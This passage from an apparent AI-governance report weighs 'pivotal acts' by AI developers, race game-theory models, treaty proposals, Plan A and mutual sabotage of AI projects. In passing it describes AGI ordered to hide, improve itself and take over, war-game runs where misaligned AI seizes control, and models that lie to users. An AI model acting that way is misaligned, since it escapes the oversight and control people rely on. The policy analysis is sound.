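Burning the chips would not be enough, because factories could make new ones and governments would treat the people responsible as enemies. The developer would need to defeat or win over every major state and then enforce its ban for years, which comes close to governing the world. A pivotal act was attractive because a limited task might require only a limited kind of alignment, but most of that advantage disappears if the task grows into governing the world.

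The fifty uploaded researchers from the Arbital example would not have to destroy anyone's property. If their nearest rival were six months behind, they would have 5,000 years to think before it caught up. But they could not run physical experiments any faster, so they would face the same bottleneck as automated AI researchers. The AI that made the uploads would also have to be very good at neuroscience. A computer that can run human minds at high speed can probably also run artificial ones that are at least as capable, so superintelligence might arrive before the first upload. Defenders reply that a limited AI could build a scanning system and train it on small pieces of living tissue, then on increasingly complex animals, before anyone used it on a human.

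A developer could instead use its AI to enhance living researchers, for example with drugs, implants or genetic changes. Enhanced humans would probably keep roughly human motives, which would make them easier to trust than a new kind of mind. But if the method worked only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would start work about twenty years later. On Yudkowsky's estimate of how fast dangerous AI spreads, several other developers would have caught up long before then. Slow enhancement therefore makes sense only if something else stops the race.

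The mildest candidate is an AI adviser that persuades governments to stop AI development themselves. Yudkowsky has mocked a weak version, in which GPT-4 improves public debate by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter. He thinks this would be "cool" but would not stop any rival. A much stronger adviser might, but if it succeeded through superhuman manipulation, it would be as dangerous as any weapon, and governments that noticed would regard it as one. An honest adviser can succeed only if there is a true case for stopping that politicians find convincing, and human advisers might be able to make that case too.

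An act can also succeed but gain little time. In one scenario from the forum debates, a man called Dave launches an AI with the approval of the UN Security Council. The AI permanently shuts down every competing project and prevents technical mistakes in whatever the authorities build next. But pressure from inside the new regime forces a quick decision about which values to give a more powerful successor AI. One proposal has an unnoticed flaw that would cause humanity to die out gradually over a few dozen generations. Dave's act is pivotal because it prevents almost certain extinction, but people still have little time to find the flaw. Such pressure is plausible because anyone who controlled an AI like Dave's would have to worry about leaks, coups and their own successors.

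### Which claims the critics reject

Few critics deny that dangerous AI would spread, but some doubt that its spread would be fatal. A reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch's first post on the subject, suggested that the owners of a safe AI could make everyone else harder to harm. They could deploy vaccines against new viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, and help rivals reach agreements. Then nobody would have to stop other developers in advance. The reader conceded that a cautious leading project might be too slow to stay ahead of less cautious ones.

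Christiano has a similar hope. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he expects aligned systems to use up the "free energy" that an unaligned one could exploit to grow explosively. If companies and armies already employ capable AI, a rogue system finds fewer easy opportunities. One objection is that aligned systems would leave some opportunities open to an unaligned one because taking them would be illegal or monstrous. This dispute may depend most on how many such opportunities there are and how much power they offer.

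In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team were divided on the claim that humans can't stop the spread by themselves. One thought that cooperation between Western AI companies might be enough, especially if AGI was close. Another wrote that extreme things can happen in global politics under extreme circumstances. Christiano thinks an agreement not to build powerful AI would be very difficult, but he still gives restrictive policies a much better chance than Yudkowsky gives human survival. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a proposal, separate from Greenblatt's plan of the same name, that depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly.

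Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody will probably build unsafe AGI if the world lets every project continue, but he denies that the first developer must therefore stop the others by force. He argues that long before AGI, companies will have surprising capabilities they can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He thinks the mistake is to assume that technologists will have to do everything themselves.

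Yudkowsky and others answered with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. In 2022 the world had not banned it, although everyone knows what a plague is and no large industry depends on the research. Stopping AI should be much harder. Critch's supporters replied that states care most about threats to themselves, so a demonstration that AI could overthrow a government might move them more than a dangerous virus does. That is plausible, but Covid-19 also put great strain on governments and did not lead to a ban.

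The DeepMind researchers listed the need for a pivotal act among the claims they disagreed with most. They agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but not that it has to be a few people taking a single unilateral action. One of them thought that a strategy humans could understand, carried out on a human timescale, would probably be enough. Another wrote that an AGI would do more good by explaining the risks of misalignment or devising better regulation.

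Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts. He quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* but draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody should advocate a pivotal act, because any act large enough to work is unsafe in the hands of a single actor. Several DeepMind researchers accepted Yudkowsky's claim for sudden, gameboard-flipping actions, but one thought there might be engineering solutions that don't need a powerful, general-purpose agent.

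Christiano expects AI to become very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he writes, it should also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research, so many modest contributions could take the place of a pivotal act. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about the same thing in a later conversation in 2021. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, said the crux was how useful "shallow" AI would get before dangerous things happened. Yudkowsky argued that systems often have thresholds, and that people picture AI's development as smooth only because they don't know the details yet. Ngo answered that AI's impact would have few sudden thresholds because humans would fill in whatever the machines couldn't yet do. Yudkowsky said his own model included something similar, which was partly why he expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it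 could bypass the human economy entirely. He doubted that being able to debate economics with a professor would make an AI able to do science.

By the end of 2026, Ngo and Christiano look partly right, since AI makes a real contribution to AI research and humanity has survived. Yudkowsky could answer that these systems have more general intelligence than the ones he was discussing, and that speeding up research is far from ending the danger. Gradual progress doesn't settle the matter either, because AI could improve smoothly and still become able to kill everyone before it became able to make everyone safe.

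### When progress is gradual

Gradual progress would make a pivotal act harder to carry out. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes a world where developers have aligned AGI, but it is not far enough ahead of everything else to do anything as spectacular as destroying the world's chips. Its owners would have to sabotage competing projects by hacking, then monitor the world to prevent new ones. They might not dare to try, and an attempt might fail or escalate into nuclear war. A government would be more likely than a company to make the attempt, but the risk of nuclear escalation would also be greater. If nobody acts, AGI spreads until somebody orders one to hide, improve itself and take over.

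One reader found a contradiction here. If whoever attacks first wins, the first attack would be a pivotal act, so such an act can't be very difficult. The essay's author replied that a successful act can still be bloody, and that decent people will put off a bloody act longer than ruthless people will. The person who finally acts may therefore be the one the world should fear most. After this discussion, the author changed the forecast and now expects that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if it is risky.

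The United States faced a similar choice early in the nuclear age. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted a surprise nuclear attack on Moscow, which might in theory have preserved American nuclear supremacy. The essay *winning arms races* points out that this plan was workable but was never going to happen. A lead does little for a developer who won't do what is needed to keep it. Developers who hope their AGI will suggest a better idea will get no help if the only ideas that would work are ones they have already refused to carry out.

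Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know how anyone would get into a position to carry out a pivotal act, even if alignment were solved, though this problem looks easier to him than alignment. He doesn't expect the current owners of the big AI companies, or their governments, to knowingly go along with one. His best suggestion is that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. A sceptic objects that larger states would be very tempted to seize the AGI from such a small country.

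### The harm done by the intention

Critch mainly objects to what would happen in the years before the act. He asks readers to imagine an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by hacking, destroying hardware, running media campaigns or making threats. It has to hire people who are willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. These people will distrust their collaborators, who will then stop wanting to work with them. As the institution grows, its staff will also start to suspect each other, because every new employee with different opinions might betray the plan. If the institution eventually has a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly as a result.

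Outsiders will learn of the plan, if only because employees change jobs. Rival developers will then fear for their property, and even for their physical safety in case an attack on their hardware goes wrong. Frightened people take more risks and are more desperate to be first. Critch adds that the head of such a company would also have reason to be nervous, because developers who are ready to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might one day steal a copy of the AGI and use it against their employer.

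States would react even more strongly than companies. Christiano points out that a developer powerful enough to restrict computers everywhere could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how forcefully governments would respond. Katzke and Futerman describe the same danger in a race between states, but a company has no army to protect it.

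There is little direct evidence for Critch's predictions, because he knew of no successful AI company that had adopted such a plan. In 2022 he wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to support the idea, and that this relieved him. But he had met at least a dozen people who sincerely believed that AI companies should shut each other down by force, and many more who joked about it in ways that outsiders could easily take seriously.

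Some people who share Critch's worries still think such an act could be right. They would not found a company to carry it out, but they think well-meaning developers who happen to gain the ability to stop all dangerous projects should do so. They argue that this norm need not cause a race, since good people would be equally happy for any other good person to win. But competitors can't tell who is good. If they know that every leading developer has a moral duty to shut them down, they have much the same reason to be afraid as if the developer had planned it from the start.

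### How the prospect of an act changes a race

A simple model in *Claim*, a short forum post about pivotal acts and race dynamics, makes Critch's point about racing more precise. Two equally capable developers each choose between racing and holding back. Disaster is worth −1 to both, the status quo is worth 0, and winning is worth u. If only one developer races, disaster occurs with probability p, and otherwise that developer wins. Racing alone therefore has a positive expected value if (1 − p) × u is greater than p, or equivalently if p is below u/(1 + u).

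If u is 0.5, a developer will race alone as long as the probability of disaster is below 33%. Suppose the winner could use its AI to control all further AI development, and that this raises u to 1. The developer will then accept a probability of disaster of up to 50%, because the prize is larger, even though the technology is no safer.

The post's algebra was done by computer and not carefully checked, but its formulas for when racing is worthwhile are correct, including those for when the rival races too. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a rival's victory is worth 0, and p is 60%. If both developers race, they are equally likely to win. A pivotal act ends the race at the first success, so the world risks disaster only once. Without one, the other developer carries on and the world runs the same risk again. The table shows what a developer can expect on average.

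| Who races | If the winner can stop the other | If the winner can't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| This developer alone | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Its rival alone | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Both | −0.4 | −0.76 |

If the rival holds back, the developer should hold back too, whether or not a pivotal act is possible. If the rival races, the developer should join only if an act is possible. In that case, joining improves its expected result from −0.6 to −0.4, because it might win and adds nothing to the danger. If no act is possible, joining makes the result worse, because it adds a second chance of disaster. So when an act is possible, the developer should race as soon as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race. Otherwise, it should hold back whatever it expects the rival to do.

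The developer is less likely to hold back if it fears what its rival would do after winning. Suppose it expects a victorious rival to destroy the developer's hardware and seize control, and so values the rival's victory at −0.5 instead of 0. If a pivotal act is possible, the developer will then race when it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above 40%, rather than above 50%.

The post wrongly claims that mutual restraint is never a "trembling-hand" equilibrium, meaning that it would not survive a small chance that one side races by mistake. In the example with u at 1 and a rival's victory at 0, restraint survives any such chance below 50%. This leaves hope for agreements, since two developers who can check on each other might both hold back even though either could use a victory to stop the other. The situation is then the trust dilemma of Katzke and Futerman. At a lower probability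 of disaster, such as 40%, racing is the better choice even if the rival is certain to hold back, so that hope is gone.

The model also sets the value of the status quo at 0, which Yudkowsky would not accept. If holding back leads to disaster in 90% of cases, because somebody else builds a dangerous AI later, then the status quo is worth −0.9. A developer with u at 0.5 should then race alone unless its own probability of causing a disaster is above 93%. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about other developers but has ordinary confidence in their own engineers therefore has a strong reason to race, which makes the two beliefs much more dangerous together than either is alone. Yudkowsky avoids this conclusion because he thinks any developer using present methods would almost certainly fail as well.

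### Many actors instead of one

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware in emergencies, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but that AGI developers are the wrong people to do it. In his second post he imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices disables any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on everybody, it would be a pivotal act. Critch would rather have several states and companies each design, build or install a part of it. He claims that this is safer and more practical than leaving it to one company, but not that it will succeed.

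Yudkowsky thought the proposal vague and asked how the people in charge would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part, and who would make sure that what he called a "world global dictatorship" remained friendly to its citizens. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such plan is. Another reader pointed out that a network based in the United States might identify a rogue AI in China or Russia and would then have to attack a foreign country, perhaps by mistake.

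These questions are fair, and Critch's example doesn't answer them. But they apply to any enforced ban, including one that a single developer imposes with its AGI. That developer would also have to monitor every computer and deal with countries that refused, without the consent of any government. Spreading the work over many actors at least gives some of them the power to object. The strongest reason for preferring a single actor is speed, since dozens of states may not agree within the two years that Yudkowsky allows. How much weight this reason deserves depends on whether governments would ever agree, and MIRI itself has since turned to persuading them.

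### Judging the act without the reactions to it

Some of Critch's critics agree that planning a unilateral act causes the problems he lists, but say he should have compared the two routes. One of them guessed that aiming for a unilateral act makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after rivals react. Planners do need that comparison, but nobody has supported the guess with a calculation. The guess is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's admission that he can't see how any developer would realistically get the chance.

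Most arguments for a pivotal act fail to account for how others would react to the plan. They describe a scenario that starts on the day a developer has an aligned AGI, with its rivals and their governments still behaving as they do now. A planner can correct for this by starting the scenario several years earlier and assuming that everyone affected has heard of the plan.

Suppose a company expects to be six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs five months to align its system before acting, which leaves a month to spare. If the rival hears of the plan and saves two months by skipping safety tests, the lead shrinks to four months. The company must then either act with a system it hasn't finished aligning or give up the plan. In both cases, the rival has become less careful in response to the plan.

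## Political causes: a verified halt, a ban or mutual sabotage

Governments could also flip the gameboard by agreeing to stop AI development, banning superintelligence at home, or threatening to sabotage each other's projects. MIRI now hopes for an agreement. It worked on the mathematics of alignment for most of its history, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it no longer expected research to succeed in time. The next year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

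MIRI's governance team followed the book with a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

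### What a halt has to control

AI improves because developers use more computing power and researchers find better algorithms, so the treaty restricts both. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

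Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for training, 16 chips need 18 days for a run of 10^22 operations and about five years for a run of 10^24, so a small owner would need a long time to break the main rule.

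But these figures hold only if algorithms stop improving. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the owner of sixteen chips could then train it in 18 days without permission. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

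Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they can't see how a halt would last without it. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

### What inspectors would have to see

Inspectors would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police trace them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each superpower would assume the other was hiding chips. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them.

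Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. The agreement would allow running existing models but not training large new ones, and inspectors would probably need continuous physical access at first to tell the difference. Better monitoring devices could reduce that need. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the devices for a similar agreement would take one to two years to get ready.

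Research is harder to observe than data centres, but relatively few people can do it. Scher and colleagues put the number at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. Developers of medium-sized models would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

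Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that chip smuggling could defeat an agreement even if both sides were sincere. If China doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't prove that they aren't in a secret project. He would therefore either enforce the US export controls properly or repeal them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their draft treaty: the chips would still exist, so a state that withdrew might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, such a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they judged this too costly to demand. They also want the halt to begin before AI can automate much AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as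 how they train new ones. AI already contributes substantially to AI research, so a treaty signed in 2027 or later might need harsher terms than the 2025 draft.

### A slow climb instead of a halt

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China let AI advance slowly under inspection, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and his five co-authors recommend this course, which they call Plan A.

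| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments begin the deal, then trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect |
| Early 2030s | Both raise a shared cap on AI capability, at the same time and by the same amount |
| Mid-2030s | They stop at AI that matches the best human experts |
| Until about 2040 | Very large numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside secured data centres |
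| 2040 | Developers build superintelligence, if alignment research has succeeded |

The dates after 2035 are flexible, and the pause can last as long as alignment remains unsolved. Even in this slow version, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the participating countries limit economic growth to one doubling per year.

Plan A predicts that inspectors will find about 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, and by then the inspected projects should be far ahead. Under MIRI's halt, the legal projects stand still, so even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them. Scher and colleagues therefore focus on the absolute number of hidden chips, while Plan A focuses mainly on their share.

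Kokotajlo also argues that if a secret project with 1.5% of the chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could presumably do it in a few months with the remaining chips. Anyone who thinks secret projects make an agreement hopeless should therefore be even more alarmed about having no agreement. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says that team members had different intuitions about them.

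The two proposals differ most on research. Plan A would require companies to publish everything about how they train AI except the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Outsiders could then spot dangerous work quickly, and no company could secretly train its AI to favour its owners. A critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement fears that this openness would spread an algorithm that lets people build superintelligence on modest hardware. He would have Chinese and American officials monitor each other's laboratories and keep the results secret. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it secretly. Neither openness nor secrecy helps much once such an algorithm exists. Plan A includes measures to slow the search for it, but they are weaker than MIRI's ban.

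### If the deal breaks down

Plan A lets companies build many more data centres, which makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines a country that is a year away from superintelligence when the deal starts in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the extra chips might let that country build superintelligence in a month. He therefore wants each superpower to be able to destroy the other's new chips, either with remote switches or by taking over data centres in third countries. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that neither would have to fire missiles at the other's territory.

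Tom Davidson objects that this threat deters less than nuclear weapons do. A country that destroys its rival's chips can expect to lose its own, and by then much of its economy will depend on them. A government might therefore break the deal, betting that the other side would rather tolerate the breach. Kokotajlo agrees that this could happen, but replies that a government that doesn't use the switch must think the danger is smaller than the economic loss. However, he also says that his greatest worry is regulators approving something dangerous by mistake, and a government that made the same mistake would not use the switch.

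Davidson would rather stop the construction of new data centres and let algorithms improve, because a country that broke the deal would then have to spend years building chips. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. A large stock of chips would also let developers choose a safer method that needed, say, ten times as much computing power.

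Plan A or something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening, by its authors' estimate, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. This estimate is loose, and Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his view of how likely adoption is. He told Axios' *First look* that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.

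### Would the two governments agree?

The scenario assumes that the United States makes wise decisions, but it is meant to portray China's behaviour realistically. Kokotajlo suggests that China might accept if its leaders came to fear losing control of AI or realised that they couldn't catch up. He thinks that probably neither has happened yet, and that they expect their position to improve with time.

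Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington is unlikely to accept the terms that make Plan A attractive to China, which are access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Kokotajlo answers that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout, but that lead is worth less to Washington if China can read all of its research.

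A more basic objection is that each state does best by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model in which a leading state and a lagging state each choose to race or pause. The outcome depends on four variables.

- Δ is the leader's lead in capability, and 0 means that the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser of the race does as well as the winner, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
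- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, which both states bear. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, a lead counts for less.

Roussel and colleagues estimate that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. This figure is their own judgement of what surveys of AI researchers imply. In those surveys, the typical estimate of the risk of extinction was around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A state that pauses takes no such risk but becomes less likely to win.

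If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses gives a boost of B = 0.15/σ. The laggard prefers to join a pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

The leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races if

C ≥ (0.85 × W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

To get the other state's threshold, we replace P with 1 − P in the first formula and 1 − P with P in the second.

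Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the leader is slightly ahead (Δ = 0.1). The table shows how high C must be before each state pauses, at two levels of uncertainty.

| Decision to pause | C needed if σ = 0.1 | C needed if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Leader, even if the laggard races | 4.3 | 1.4 |
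| Laggard, even if the leader races | 13.4 | 2.9 |

At the lower level of uncertainty, a mutual race is the only stable outcome while C is below 2.8, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 2.8 and 4.3, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. This world is Trust, the trust dilemma of Katzke and Futerman. Above 4.3, in Safe Harmony, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. The fourth world, Subversion, appears when the lead is larger. With Δ at 0.2 and C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

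When C is 3, the laggard does slightly better by pausing than by racing, provided the leader really pauses. If both states pause, the laggard has a 27% chance of a victory worth 1, so pausing is worth 0.27. If it races alone, its chance rises to 62%, but the risk of losing control reduces the value of victory to 0.4, so racing is worth only 0.25.

The model leaves out verification, but we can use its payoffs to estimate how much each side would need. With C at 3, the laggard should pause only if it is at least 86% sure that the leader will, while the leader needs to be only 17% sure that the laggard will. The laggard has much more to lose by trusting a false promise, so inspections may need to be strictest in the leading country.

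If the 15% figure is 30% instead, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of 1.3, but it becomes the only stable outcome at 11 rather than 4.3. The second threshold rises because, in the model, a riskier race is also a faster one, which makes it more dangerous to pause while the other side races. A higher risk thus makes an agreement more attractive and also makes the two sides more dependent on checking it.

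A "pause" in this model is closer to Plan A than to MIRI's halt, because states that pause continue towards superintelligence, slowly and with perfect safety, until one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues point out other simplifications, such as treating each state as a single actor that chooses only once. They are right that self-interest doesn't always favour racing, but governments may not think C is high enough. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of 2023 as evidence that governments take the danger more seriously, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025.

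### A ban in one country

The United States could also act first. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September. The bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

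The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. These are sensible concerns, but they are hard to define in law. Scher and colleagues note that current models lie to their users, so a literal ban on AI that can deceive people might cover products on sale today. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, so someone would have to decide how much deception to allow. A limit on training operations is a cruder measure of danger, but inspectors can apply it before a system exists.

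A domestic ban would gain little time if Chinese companies caught up within six months, as Scher and colleagues expect. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, because Chinese companies copy many of their ideas from American companies. Both could be right, since a Chinese company might catch up by copying and then slow down once it had nobody left to copy.

Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had started with domestic regulation. Ngo had criticised the plan for assuming that the United States couldn't regulate AI until China did the same, and Kokotajlo largely accepts the criticism. He thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already restricted its own companies. He suggests, for example, making companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25–50%.

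Casar and Sanders also want international agreements, which their bill would have the new department pursue with the State Department. President Trump, however, sees AI as a race. In the week they presented the bill, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In the model, this means that W is 1, the value at which a pause is hardest to sustain.

### Holding each other back by sabotage

A state might hold back without any agreement if it expected its rivals to attack its project. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state seeks dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project, first covertly, for example by corrupting a training run,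 then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They claim that the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman start from similar incentives and conclude that a race could lead to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of war can prevent a race, as long as every state knows what will provoke an attack. That requires states to detect a threatening project in time, which is difficult. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, and the decisive step might be a new algorithm. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage, which has a good chance of working against companies with thousands of employees but would work less well against a small, well-guarded team.

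It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI research advances in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company developing a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which American experts consider dangerous but the Chinese regulator does not. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states explain in advance which projects they consider destabilising, in particular an attempt by one state to set off an intelligence explosion. That would help, but a state could still advance gradually and stop just short of what others had declared destabilising.

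An attack could escalate because the attacker and the victim may both have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities and agreeing on a ladder of responses, so that a cyberattack doesn't look like the start of a war. These precautions would make sabotage safer, but they require a good deal of cooperation between states that are threatening each other.

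Even successful sabotage may only slow a project down. Suppose a rival needs three months to prepare each attack, and each attack sets the project back two months. The project still advances by one month in every three. To stop it, the rival would have to attack more often or do more lasting damage, and either would increase the risk of war. Sabotage is more useful as a last resort for enforcing a treaty. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but its members could then disrupt a project that continued regardless.

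### Which of these would be a flip?

A verified halt on MIRI's terms would probably pass the four-part test, assuming alignment is hard and needs decades. It would greatly improve the odds and make slow foundational research a better plan than hasty measures for the next model. Its main weakness is that it could be reversed, because the chips would remain. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. If the stages took ten years, the change might be too gradual to count as a flip, although it could still be very beneficial.

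Plan A would meet the tests of size and strategy if it worked as described. It is meant to be reversible in one respect, since destroying the new chips is supposed to restore the situation of 2029 if the deal fails. Whatever researchers had learned about alignment in the meantime would remain, so the deal would have to last long enough for them to learn something important. Astral Codex Ten gives two discouraging precedents: the New START treaty on nuclear arms, which expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo's team has played out about ten versions of Plan A as war games. In roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power without opening up research and made little progress on alignment. Then a new US administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

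A ban in the United States alone would mostly slow development, and so would Kokotajlo's 80/20 rule. Either could lead to a flip if it persuaded China to negotiate. Mutual sabotage is harder to classify. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that it already restrains the great powers, it is part of the present gameboard, but a first successful attack on a leading AI project might still change the best strategy suddenly. Such an attack could start a war just as easily as it could stop a race.

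An agreement to pause flips the gameboard when verification makes pausing the better choice, but planners usually date the flip from the day governments sign. In the worked case above, the laggard does better to race unless it is at least 86% sure that the leader has paused. A signature might raise its confidence only from 50% to 60%. If inspectors then found the leader's chips and saw what they were doing, its confidence might rise to 90%, which would be enough to make pausing its best choice. Monitoring devices may take one or two years to get ready, so this could happen long after the signing. Planners who can give a date for the signing but not for the first inspection are making this mistake.

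## Whether a crisis brings about a decisive political shift

Few governments would accept a halt, a ban or Plan A today. Many people who favour such measures expect a warning shot to make voters and officials accept them. The months since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, are a test of this expectation. Political scientists have also studied how earlier crises affected policy, and their findings help interpret the result.

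### Why policy is stable and then changes suddenly

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of how crises affect policy. Between 1976 and 1979 Kingdon held 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who dealt with health or transport in Washington, and he reconstructed 23 cases in which an idea caught on or failed to. In his account, officials worry about problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections, all largely independently of each other. A policy window opens when a crisis or a change of government lets advocates attach their proposal to a problem while politicians are willing to act. The window usually closes quickly, sometimes because officials feel they have already dealt with the matter and sometimes because nobody has a workable proposal.

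Kingdon didn't think a crisis was enough on its own. Crises mattered more in transport, where everybody can see a collapsed bridge, than in health, but even in transport they mostly strengthened a worry that officials already had.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at practically the same time. He counted newspaper stories and analysed testimony before Congress to measure the effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that the effects depended largely on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists pressed for research and safer buildings. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress talked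 mostly about relief.

A crisis can end a political deadlock when proposals are ready, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, largely over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Within seventeen months of the spill, it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let the states keep their own rules. Much of the act came from proposals made before the spill.

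Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones recorded how much the US budget for each of several dozen purposes changed each year from 1947 onwards, adjusted for inflation. Most changes were tiny. Medium-sized changes were rarer, and huge ones far more common, than in a bell curve, which the changes should roughly follow if governments adjusted smoothly to new information.

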